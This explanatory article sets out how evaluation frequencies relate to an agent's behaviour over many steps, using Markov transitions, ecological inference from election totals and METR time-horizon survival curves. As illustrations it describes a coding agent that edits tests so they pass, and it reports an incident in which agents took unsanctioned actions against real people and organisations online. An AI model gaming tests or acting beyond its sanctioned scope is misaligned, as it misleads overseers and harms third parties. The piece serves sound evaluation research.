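# What a model's evaluation frequencies reveal about its behaviour over many steps

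## Overall rates and transition probabilities

In an evaluation, a tester gives an AI system an input and scores the output by some rule. For a large language model, a program that generates text in response to a prompt, testers usually summarize the scores as a frequency, for example that the model gave a harmful answer in 2% of the test outputs or solved 63% of the problems. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes single-turn tests (one prompt, one response, one grade) as the main method for earlier language models.

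Many models now work as agents, calling a tool, reading the result and acting again, often over many turns. The guide warns that mistakes in such work "can propagate and compound", so people who deploy an agent want to know how likely it is to start misbehaving during a long task, and whether it will then continue or stop. A misbehaviour frequency of 2% only partly answers these questions, because two models with the same frequency can differ widely in how often they start misbehaving and how long they continue. Elementary probability can describe this difference exactly.

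### States, rates and transitions

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program until a set of automatic tests passes. At each step it outputs one command, edit or message. Sometimes it edits the tests so that they pass, instead of fixing the program. A reviewer can read the record and label each step "on task" or "misbehaving". That label is the agent's *state* at that step. It classifies the output and implies nothing about what happens inside the model. The ordered record of one run is a *trajectory*, a word Anthropic also uses to mean a transcript.

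The *overall rate*, which statisticians call an unconditional probability, is the share of all tested outputs that show a behaviour, whatever came before them. If the reviewer finds 200 edits to the tests among 10,000 steps, the overall rate is 2%. A *conditional rate* is the share of outputs following a stated history that show the behaviour. If, in the same record, 180 of the 200 steps directly after an edit to the tests are also edits to the tests, the conditional rate after such an edit is 90%.

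A *transition probability* is the chance that an agent will be in a particular state at the next step, given its current state. With two states, two of these probabilities are enough: the chance of going from on task to misbehaving ("entry") and the chance of going back ("exit"). *Persistence* is the chance that a state continues to the next step, so the persistence of misbehaviour is one minus the exit probability, or 90% for this agent. A state with a persistence of exactly 1 is an *absorbing state*, which the agent never leaves once it has entered. For example, an agent that has deleted the only copy of a customer's files cannot return to the state "files intact".

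Calculations over many steps usually rely on the *Markov assumption*, which is that the next state depends only on the present state. For the coding agent, this would mean that if it is on task now, its chance of editing the tests next is the same whether it has never edited them or edited them ten steps ago and then returned to the task. There is good reason to doubt this, since a language model generates each output from the text before it, and that text normally includes its own past edits. The reviewer could split "on task" into two states, "on task, no earlier lapse" and "on task after an earlier lapse". The assumption might then hold for the larger set of states, but this would need to be tested on real trajectories.

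### Three numbers that all go by the name of "the rate"

If someone reports that the coding agent edits tests "at a rate of 2%", the figure could come from three different measurements.

The first is a *fresh-context test*, which gives the model one prompt with no history of its own behaviour, so the result is a rate conditional on an empty record. The second is the share of bad steps among all the steps of many long runs, so it includes steps that follow earlier misbehaviour. The third is the share of runs with at least one bad step. This share can only rise as runs get longer, so it means little without the run length.

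The number of runs in which an action occurs can differ from the total number of actions, as it did in a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. The institute ran one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet, and investigators catalogued 19 such actions. The share of runs with at least one action is 10/122, or about 8%. The average number of actions per run is 19/122, or about 0.16, and misreading this as "16% of runs" would nearly double the correct share. Calculating a rate per step would also require the total number of steps in the 122 runs.

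The actions were also clustered. Investigators found the 19 actions in 10 of the 122 runs, whereas random placement would have spread them across about 18. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that, of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. These counts are consistent with a first action making a second more likely within the same run, but also with heterogeneity, meaning that some models or runs carried more risk from the start.

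### The average over prompts

A fresh-context rate is an average over prompts. Developers normally set models to generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Each prompt therefore has its own probability that a single sampled output will show the behaviour, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the elicitation probability.

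In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated these probabilities separately for each prompt. They sampled *n* outputs and counted the number *r* that showed the behaviour. They described their uncertainty about the prompt's true rate with a Beta distribution, a standard family for unknown quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters start at α and β and become α + *r* and β + *n* − *r* after the data are included, and the distribution narrows as samples accumulate.

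On MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts for comparing two models' answers, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were each preferred roughly half the time on average. This average does not show that each model did better on different prompts. GPT-4o mini was estimated to have a more than 75% chance of being preferred on 23 prompts, GPT-4.1 nano had the same advantage on about 20 others, and neither won consistently on the rest.

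The same method found a probable weakness in GPT-4o mini, which refused most of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench more than 95% of the time. Kher and colleagues estimated a 0.9 probability that the model refused at least one request less than 2% of the time. Anyone who sent such a request repeatedly would get a harmful answer on almost every attempt. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, a single run answered 17 of 27 correctly, or 63%. Repeated runs lowered the estimate to 54%, and the most likely number of questions that the agent could answer more than 90% of the time was six. These estimates treat the prompts as a fixed set and as independent of one another, so they do not extend to prompts outside those benchmarks.

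Small samples make the problem worse. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts from the point that a prompt with no failures in a few samples may still have a failure probability above zero. For example, a prompt that fails 2% of the time will give ten clean outputs in a row about 82% of the time. Rewording adds another source of variation, so *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) aims to measure each question's success probability across its different wordings.

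Jones and colleagues separate three summaries of the elicitation probabilities in a set of *n* queries. The worst-query risk is the largest of them. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one output shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

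If each of 50 queries has a 2% probability of eliciting the behaviour, the worst-query risk is 2%, no query exceeds a threshold of one half, and the aggregate risk is about 64%. If one query always elicits the behaviour and the other 49 never do, the average probability is still 2%, but the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are both 100%.

The multiplication in that formula is valid when the model answers each query separately. In a single run, however, each output becomes part of the input to the next step. An evaluator who predicts a 50-step run by raising 0.98 to the fiftieth power assumes that the rate stays at 0.98 regardless of the earlier outputs.

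### Three systems with the same 2%

Three hypothetical systems illustrate how much that assumption can matter. Each has a good state and a bad state, and a pooled rate of 2% bad steps over many long runs.

In system A, each step independently has a 2% chance of being bad. System B has a 0.2% chance per step of moving from the good state to the bad one, and a 9.8% chance per step of moving back. In system C, 2% of runs are bad at every step and the rest are never bad.

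| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of entry, per step | 2% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Chance of exit, per step | 98% | 9.8% | 0 |
| Persistence of the bad state | 2% | 90.2% | 100% |
| Mean length of a bad spell | 1.02 steps | 10.2 steps | the whole run |
| Chance that a run now in the good state goes bad within 50 steps | 64% | 9.5% | 0 |

The last row depends only on the entry probability. To avoid the bad state for 50 steps, a run must stay out of it at every step, so the chance of going bad is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ in A and 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ in B. The mean length of a bad spell depends only on the exit probability, and is 1/*x* steps if the chance of leaving is *x* at every step.

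These differences matter to anyone supervising the systems. A typical 50-step run of A contains one isolated lapse at an unpredictable point. Most runs of B have no lapses, but a lapse tends to persist once it starts, so halting the run at the first bad output would prevent about nine-tenths of the bad steps in that lapse. In C, checking the first step identifies every bad run.

System B also shows that the three meanings of "the rate" can give very different figures for the same system. Suppose every run begins as though the model had just been in the good state. A fresh-context test then finds bad behaviour in 0.2% of outputs, the pooled rate over long runs is 2%, and 9.5% of 50-step runs contain at least one bad step. A reader given only one of these figures could misjudge either of the others by a large factor.

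In *A Point on Discrete versus Continuous State-Space Markov Chains*, Muia and Longla (2024) give the factor by which the influence of the present state is multiplied at every step: (*a* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall rate and *a* is the persistence. For B the factor is 0.9. Ten steps after a bad step, the chance of a bad step is still 36%, and after 50 steps it is 2.5%, almost the overall rate. For A the factor is zero, so a bad step does not change the chance that the next step is bad.

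### What follows from a stable 2%

The pooled rate in a system like B comes from a balance of flows. Write *s* for the share of runs in the bad state, *e* for the entry probability and *x* for the exit probability. At the next step the bad runs are those that were bad and stayed, *s*(1 − *x*), plus those that were good and entered, (1 − *s*)*e*. The share is stable when the runs that leave match the runs that enter:

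*sx* = (1 − *s*)*e*, which gives *s* = *e*/(*e* + *x*)

In the steady state, the share of runs in the bad state equals the probability of entering it divided by the sum of the probabilities of entering and leaving it. This gives 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98) for A and 0.002/(0.002 + 0.098) for B, both 2%. For C, the formula gives 0/0 because no run ever changes state, so the share stays at its starting value.

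In the formula, the share depends only on the ratio of entry to exit. If both fall to a tenth of their value, the share stays the same but bad spells last ten times as long. Unemployment figures show the same pattern. In *What Hides Behind an Unemployment Rate*, Blanchard and Portugal (1998) compared Portugal and the United States over 15 years in which both had an average unemployment rate of about 6.5%. The flow of workers into unemployment, in proportion to the labour force, was less than a third as large in Portugal, but spells of unemployment there lasted more than three times as long, so the two differences cancelled in the overall rate.

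A stable 2% rate of bad steps limits how often a run can enter the bad state. If 200 of 10,000 steps are bad, the run can enter the bad state at most 200 times, since every entry produces a bad step. It can enter only from the 9,800 good steps, so the average chance of entry from a good step is at most 200/9,800, or 0.02/0.98, which is about 2.04%. This limit does not depend on the Markov assumption, but it applies only to the average, and a few tasks may have a much higher entry rate than the rest.

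Persistence, the chance that one occurrence follows another, has no such limit unless the behaviour takes up more than half of all steps. *Statistical Inference in Bernoulli Trials with Dependence* (Klotz, 1973) treats persistence and overall frequency as separate parameters and applies the model to rainfall. Two towns can have the same number of wet days in a year, even if rain comes in long spells in one and scattered showers in the other, so overall frequency alone does not describe the pattern. Muia and Longla report that persistence in Klotz's model must lie between the larger of 0 and (2*p* − 1)/*p*, where *p* is the overall frequency, and 1. For *p* = 2%, the second expression is negative, so persistence can be anything from 0 to 1. A model that misbehaves at 80% of steps must have a persistence of at least 75%, because there are too few good steps to separate the bad ones.

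Once *p* is known, entry and persistence determine each other. The transition matrix in Muia and Longla gives entry as *p*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*). At *a* = 0, every bad step is isolated and entry is at its maximum of 2.04%. At *a* = 1, entry is zero, as in system C.

Under the Markov assumption, the upper limit on the probability of entering the bad state at each step also means that a good run has at most about a 64% chance of going bad within 50 steps. Without that assumption, the 64% limit doesn't hold. For example, an agent that edited the tests only at every fiftieth step, perhaps because it routinely cleaned up its notes then, would have an overall rate of 2% but would misbehave within 50 steps in every run.

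The steady-state formula also requires the share of bad outputs to be stable. Suppose that runs last 50 steps and all start in the good state, and that the bad state is absorbing, with a 0.08% chance of entry per step. The pooled rate is 2%, but the share of runs in the bad state rises from 0.08% at the first step to 3.9% at the fiftieth. After 500 steps, about a third of runs would be stuck there. An evaluator can detect this by computing the share of bad outputs separately for each step number. If the share is still rising when the runs end, the formula does not apply, and the pooled rate depends on how long the runs were.

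If a system satisfies the assumptions, the overall rate and any one of entry, exit, persistence or mean spell length are enough to calculate the others. Evaluators who record the order of steps within each run can get this second measurement by counting pairs of neighbouring steps: good then good, good then bad, bad then good, and bad then bad. Among 200 bad steps, about 4 would be followed directly by another bad step in A, about 180 in B and nearly all 200 in C. Estimating transitions from totals alone is harder, but election analysts have long had to attempt it.

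## Election totals and the voters who switched

An analyst comparing two elections knows how many votes each party received in each, but not how any one person voted, because the ballot is secret. Suppose the same 1,000 people vote both times and Party A's total rises from 400 to 450. All 400 supporters may have stayed and 50 others joined them, or all 400 may have left and 450 of the other 600 replaced them. The totals are the same either way, but support for Party A has a persistence of 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

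*Ecological inference* is social scientists' term for working out what individuals did from totals for their groups or areas. An evaluator has to do the same if the only available figures are the numbers of misbehaving runs at each step.

### Robinson's correlations

Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 US census to compare group data with individual data. Across the country's nine census divisions, the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate had a correlation of 0.946, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. The group correlation also depended on the boundaries, and fell to 0.773 when Robinson used the 48 states instead.

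For immigrants, the correlation across divisions even had the opposite sign from the correlation across individuals. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3.1% of people born in the country, so the individual correlation was positive (0.118). But divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, so the correlation across divisions was negative (−0.619). This can happen if immigrants settle mainly in places where the native-born are unusually literate.

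Robinson explained the problem using a table for each area, with literate and illiterate people in the rows and foreign-born and native-born people in the columns. The group correlation uses only the row and column totals, and many different sets of numbers inside the table add up to the same totals. An evaluator who finds that tasks with many bad steps early on also have many later could make the same mistake, by concluding that bad steps persist within runs when the tasks only differ in how often bad steps occur.

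### Bounds and regression

Two methods published in 1953 tried to recover something about individuals from the totals. Duncan and Davis pointed out that the totals rule out some possibilities. Suppose a share *X* of the people in a precinct voted in one election and a share *T* of the same people voted in the next. The share who voted in both cannot be larger than either *X* or *T*, and cannot be smaller than *X* + *T* − 1. Dividing by *X* gives limits on the persistence of voting, *a*:

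max(0, (*X* + *T* − 1)/*X*) ≤ *a* ≤ min(1, *T*/*X*)

If turnout was 80% and then 70%, between 62.5% and 87.5% of the earlier voters must have voted again. These limits require no assumption about how people behave, but they are often wide.

Goodman's method uses the differences between precincts. If *e* is the share of earlier non-voters who vote in the second election, then:

*T* = *aX* + *e*(1 − *X*)

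A single precinct gives one equation with two unknowns. With many precincts, the analyst can plot *T* against *X* and fit a straight line. The line's height at *X* = 1 estimates *a*, and its height at *X* = 0 estimates *e*. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives a condition under which this works. Both *a* and *e* may vary between precincts, but the variation must be unrelated to *X* and to precinct size.

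Fulton County, Georgia, allows an unusually direct test because it keeps a list of who voted in each election. *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) reports that 56% of 1992 voters and 6.3% of 1992 non-voters voted in 1994. Goodman's regression on the totals from 289 precincts estimated these rates at 67% and −20%. Both estimates are impossible, since the bounds showed that the first rate could be no higher than 59%, and a rate can't be negative. The condition failed because both 1992 voters and non-voters were more likely to vote in 1994 if they lived in precincts where turnout had been high in 1992, which made the regression line too steep.

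In *Bias in Ecological Regression*, Ansolabehere and Rivers derive formulas for errors of this kind. They show that the regression tends to exaggerate the difference between groups if members of a group vote more alike where the group is more concentrated and voting is more polarized in more homogeneous areas.

Courts have relied on such estimates. In a 1994 case about Ohio's State House districts, an expert witness used a version of Goodman's regression to estimate what percentage of Black voters had supported the Democratic candidate. King lists the 23 results, and 13 of them are above 100%. Those 13 are clearly wrong because they are impossible, but an estimate of 99% from the same method could be just as far from the truth without anyone noticing.

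### King's method and its critics

King combined the bounds with the regression. In each precinct, the equation for *T* restricts *a* and *e* to a line of possible pairs, and both must lie between 0 and 1. King assumed that the pairs from all precincts came from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 1. He estimated that distribution from all the lines and used it to judge where each precinct probably lay on its line.

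For Fulton County, the method gave 57% and 4.4%, much closer to the true 56% and 6.3% than Goodman's regression was. The estimate for non-voters was still almost a third too low. King also warned that 1992 turnout varied little between precincts, so the true pairs could have been at the other ends of their lines. He was confident in the result partly because of decades of survey research on who votes, which is separate from the totals.

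Freedman and colleagues reviewed the book in 1998 and disputed its claim to have found a solution. Their review, republished as *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009), reports that King's estimates were far from the truth in test data with known answers, and that the method's diagnostic checks were unreliable. A much cruder method, the neighbourhood model, was more accurate. It assumes that everyone in a precinct behaves alike, whatever their group. If 100 of a precinct's 500 voters are Hispanic and a Hispanic candidate receives 90 votes, the model attributes 18 of those votes to Hispanic voters. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the review raised interesting issues but contained misrepresentations.

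The difficulty remained in later tests. Kuriwaki and McCartan compared old and new methods on real data with known answers. All the methods tended to overestimate how differently racial groups vote and to underestimate ticket splitting, which is voting for one party for President and another for the House of Representatives. Ticket splitting is like switching parties between elections, except that the two votes are for different offices rather than on different dates. Estimates from the totals made voters look more consistent than they were. An evaluator who made the corresponding mistake would overestimate how much a model's behaviour persists from one step to the next.

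*Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* returned to using bounds instead of single best estimates, and tested the bounds on 8,430 data sets. Glynn and Wakefield (2010), in *Ecological Inference in the Social Sciences*, conclude that reliable and precise answers are rarely possible without data on individuals.

### Transitions from a series of totals

With totals for many successive periods, an analyst can use periods in place of precincts. Lee, Judge and Zellner (1970), in *Estimating the parameters of the Markov probability model*, addressed this case, in which the data are a series of shares, such as firms' shares of a market, and the aim is to estimate the transition probabilities behind them. With two states, if *s*ₜ is the share in the bad state at step *t*, the equation is:

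*s*ₜ₊₁ = *as*ₜ + *e*(1 − *s*ₜ)

This is Goodman's equation, with *X* as the share at one step and *T* as the share at the next. *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Markov chain model with macro data* (ten Cate, 2014) shows that the two problems have the same regression equation and the same likelihood function. Researchers working on one problem had rarely cited those working on the other.

The method requires *a* and *e* to be constant over time and the same for every individual. The share must also change enough from step to step, because at the steady state every step gives the same equation, *s* = *as* + *e*(1 − *s*), which has two unknowns. A constant share of 9.1% could come from an entry probability of 2% and an exit probability of 20%, or from 0.2% and 2%.

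Even when totals show a clear trend, estimates of how many people switched can vary widely. Ten Cate used a series in which the percentage of women in employment rose from 40.0% in 1986 to 55.7% in 1995. Least squares regression implied that 10% of employed women left work each year. A maximum likelihood estimate, which chooses the probabilities that make the observed totals most likely, depended on the assumed sample size. It was 8.5% for a sample of 2,200 women, about the real average, but 1.6% for 220.

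An analyst who counts the same individuals at every step can learn about transitions at the steady state. Suppose 1,000 runs have an average of 91 in the bad state, and by chance 100 are bad at one step. If 2% of the good runs turn bad at each step and 20% of the bad runs recover, the expected number of bad runs at the next step is 98. If those rates are 0.2% and 2%, it is 99.8, because fewer runs change state. *Consistently Estimating Markov Chains with Noisy Aggregate Data* (Bernstein and Sheldon, 2016) shows how to recover the transition probabilities from how successive counts vary together.

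This requires many counts, and it fails if the evaluator draws a new sample of runs for each step, because a chance excess in one sample has no effect on the next. Van Der Plas (1983) proved in *On the Estimation of the Parameters of Markov Probability Models* that a least squares estimate approaches the true values as the series gets longer, but Bernstein and Sheldon show that this no longer holds when the counts are noisy.

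### A worked example with 1,000 runs

Suppose every run of an agent starts in the good state, with an entry probability of 2% and an exit probability of 20%. At step 1, 2% of runs are bad. At step 2, 80% of those are still bad (1.6% of all runs) and 2% of the 98% that were good have entered the bad state (1.96% of all runs), so 3.56% of runs are bad in total.

An evaluator who knows only the two totals can work backwards. Since every run started in the good state, the 2% at step 1 is the entry probability. If that probability is constant, new entries account for 0.98 × 2% = 1.96% of runs at step 2. The remaining 1.6% must have stayed bad, so persistence is 1.6/2 = 80% and the exit probability is 20%. As a formula:

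*a* = (*s*₂ − *s*₁(1 − *s*₁))/*s*₁ = *s*₂/*s*₁ − 1 + *s*₁

In practice the evaluator has to estimate both shares from a sample. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a share *p* among *n* runs. If the evaluator inspects 1,000 runs at step 1 and a separate 1,000 at step 2, the standard errors are:

- for *s*₁, √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) = 0.0044
- for *s*₂, √(0.0356 × 0.9644/1,000) = 0.0059

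Both standard errors are below one percentage point, but the formula for *a* magnifies them because it divides by *s*₁, which is very small. A small error in *s*₂ changes *a* by 1/*s*₁ = 50 times as much. A small error in *s*₁ changes it by *s*₂/*s*₁² − 1 = 88 times as much, in the opposite direction. The two standard errors therefore contribute about 0.29 and 0.39. Because the samples are independent, the combined standard error is approximately √(0.29² + 0.39²) = 0.49. The estimate of 0.8 is therefore too imprecise to rule out any persistence from 0 to 1.

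Now suppose the evaluator follows the same 1,000 runs through both steps. About 20 will be bad at step 1, and the evaluator can count how many of those are still bad at step 2. The standard error of that fraction is √(0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.09.

If the evaluator inspects the same 1,000 runs but keeps only the two totals, the result lies in between. An unusually high count at step 1 tends to come with a high count at step 2, so part of the error cancels.

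| Data on 1,000 runs at each step | Standard error of persistence |
|---|---|
| Totals from separate runs | 0.49 |
| Totals from the same runs | 0.32 |
| The same runs, followed individually | 0.09 |

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an evaluator with separate samples would need about 30,000 runs at each step to match the precision of the 1,000 followed runs. Totals from later steps would add some information, but less and less as the share levels off. The share reaches 8.3% by step 10 and 9.0% by step 20, close to its steady state of 9.1%.

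### Different processes with the same totals

A larger sample would not show whether the transition probabilities are constant and the same for every run. Without those assumptions, we have only the Duncan and Davis bounds. If the shares are 2% at step 1 and 3.56% at step 2, the entry probability at step 2 is between 1.6% and 3.6%, but persistence could be anything from 0 to 100%.

ten Cate met a similar ambiguity in turnout data from Marion County, Indiana. One model gave Black residents a 26% chance of voting and other residents 33%. A rival model gave everyone in a precinct the same chance, which depended on the precinct's racial composition. The rival fitted slightly better, but ten Cate cautions that telling such models apart depends on technical details of how they are specified.

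A longer series can expose some wrong assumptions. In the worked example, constant probabilities imply a bad share of 4.78% at step 3, and a clearly different figure would count against them. But a different process can produce a series that fits perfectly. Suppose one run in eleven is vulnerable from the start. Each vulnerable run has a 22% chance per step of going bad and, once bad, never recovers. The other runs never go bad. The expected share of bad runs is again 2%, 3.56% and 4.78% at the first three steps, and it matches the original example at every later step.

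Bad spells last five steps on average in the original example and never end in this one. An evaluator with totals from separate runs could not tell the two apart, however many runs were in each sample. Totals by step number can identify transition probabilities only if the assumptions hold, and testing those assumptions requires individual sequences. Anderson and Goodman later devised formal tests that use such sequences, but here a simple count from them would be enough to tell the examples apart. Of 100 runs that are bad at one step, about 80 would still be bad at the next in the original example, and all 100 would be in this one.

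## Success rates by task length

Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks. Each point on a graph of success rate against task length comes from a different set of tasks, so the graph does not track a single long run, although it looks like it does. A risk of failure at every minute of a run can produce this curve, but so can other processes.

The best-known data of this kind come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California.

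### How METR measures a time horizon

METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The current suite has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of them and used an expert's estimate instead.

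An AI agent then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail. The score reflects only how the attempt ended. An agent that failed a four-hour task could have gone wrong at its first command or its last, and one that passed may have made mistakes and fixed them along the way.

For each agent, METR fits a curve to the share of attempts that pass at each task length *t*:

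*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls with task length, and *h* is the length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, which METR calls the agent's 50% time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had one of about 12 hours. These horizons measure how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unsupervised for 12 hours.

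### Ord's half-life

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its two basic quantities are the *survival curve* and the *hazard rate*. The survival curve, *S*(*t*), is the chance of no failure up to time *t*. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. It is conditional, like the entry probability of a bad state, and failure is an absorbing state.

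In 2025 the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this to METR's data, with the length of a task in place of time. If the hazard is a constant λ per hour of human work, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*)

The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, with a half-life of 0.693/λ hours, which is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is the same calculation as raising a per-step success rate of 0.98 to the fiftieth power to predict the success rate of a 50-step run.

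Ord found that the exponential curve, with one parameter instead of two, fitted the data about as well as METR's. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one means failing the whole task. If so, the agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

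A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would imply a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for 6 hours, so the mismatch is larger than he reported.) Ord thought people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the curve might combine people of different abilities.

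### A hazard that seems to decline

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the same data. The Weibull distribution, a standard choice in survival analysis, has a scale *c* and a shape *k*:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*c*)ᵏ)

The Weibull distribution's hazard rate is (*k*/*c*)(*t*/*c*)ᵏ⁻¹. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer something has lasted, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

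Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model. They were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. He took this to mean that agents do not accumulate errors as they go, and that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later. He also warned that the data were limited and made task length and difficulty almost impossible to separate.

The result changed Ord's mind, and in February he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He described the models' values of *k* as clustered around 0.6, at which the hazard falls by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles.

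To see what the shape changes, suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of *h* = 10 hours. The Weibull curve can be written in terms of *h* as *S*(*t*) = exp(−0.693(*t*/*h*)ᵏ), which gives:

| Shape *k* | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 20-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 25% | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |
| 0.37 | 74% | 41% | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds |

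With a lower *k*, the agent succeeds more often on tasks longer than the horizon and less often on shorter ones. Someone who needs 99% reliability could give the agent nine-minute tasks if *k* is 1, but only half-minute tasks if *k* is 0.6. If *k* is 0.37, the 99% horizon is shorter than any task in METR's suite, which starts at about one second.

### The limits of the measurements

The data cannot show which curve is right at extreme success rates. Hamilton compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic curve for 14 language models, and each fitted better for seven. The two curves nearly coincide around the 50% horizon, but Ord reports that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, and he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

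In March, METR (2026) tested the Weibull and other curves by predicting results on task families it had left out of the fit. The Weibull did about as well as the usual curve. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the most accurate predictions, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in shape between models is noise.

According to an earlier METR note on the metric's limitations (METR, 2026), more fitting would not settle the 99% horizon. Measuring it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

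METR also says its 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizons, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. This weakens an inference by Ord, who took the similar doubling times of the 50% and 80% horizons (212 and 213 days) as a sign that newer models had a lower hazard throughout a task. In the web version of his first essay, he argues that halving the hazard at every point would double the horizon at every success rate. This is true of a constant hazard but not in general. On a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, it would multiply every horizon by about 3.2. The 50% and 80% horizons would grow by the same factor in either case, but agreement between two points on one fitted curve is weaker evidence of this than agreement between two separate measurements.

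Long time horizons are now hard to measure even at a 50% success rate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so the curves for the strongest models depend heavily on results from shorter tasks. METR showed this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

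In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this was the last model on the chart. METR included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the 20-hour success rates in the table above are beyond its reliable range.

### Safer agents or different tasks

Measuring the curve more accurately would not settle why the hazard declines. Hamilton and Ord interpreted the decline as *state dependence*, in which earlier events in a run change the risk of failure later on. A coding agent might become less likely to fail as it proceeds because it has understood the program and has working code to build on. Alternatively, the decline could come from heterogeneity between tasks, with the agent's risk staying constant during each one.

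Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.9 per hour. The table shows how many attempts would survive to each point.

| Hours | Easy tasks surviving | Hard tasks surviving | All tasks surviving | Average hazard among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 90% | 41% | 66% | 0.35 |
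| 2 | 82% | 17% | 49% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 67% | 3% | 35% | 0.13 |

The average hazard starts at 0.5, halfway between 0.1 for easy tasks and 0.9 for hard ones. After two hours, most attempts at hard tasks have failed, and 83.2% of the surviving attempts are at easy ones. The average is then 0.832 × 0.1 + 0.168 × 0.9 = 0.23. It has fallen by more than half because the mix of attempts has changed, while the hazard of each surviving attempt has stayed the same.

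An evaluator who did not know about the two types would see success rates of 66%, 49% and 35% on tasks of one, two and four hours. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and four-hour rates has a *k* of about 0.66 and predicts 51% at two hours. This is close to the shape that Hamilton and Ord reported for real agents, even though every task in the example has a constant hazard.

Ord had noted in a footnote to his 2025 essay that if some tasks are easier than others per unit of time, the combined curve will imply a declining hazard, even if the hazard is constant on every task. The same objection applies to Hamilton's estimates. Significance tests on *k* do not resolve it, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards does produce a curve with *k* below 1.

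Differences in ability between people may also account for part of the gap between humans and models. Each model has its own curve, but the human curve combines many people, so it includes these differences as well as differences between tasks. The extra variation would lower the human *k* even if each person's hazard were constant.

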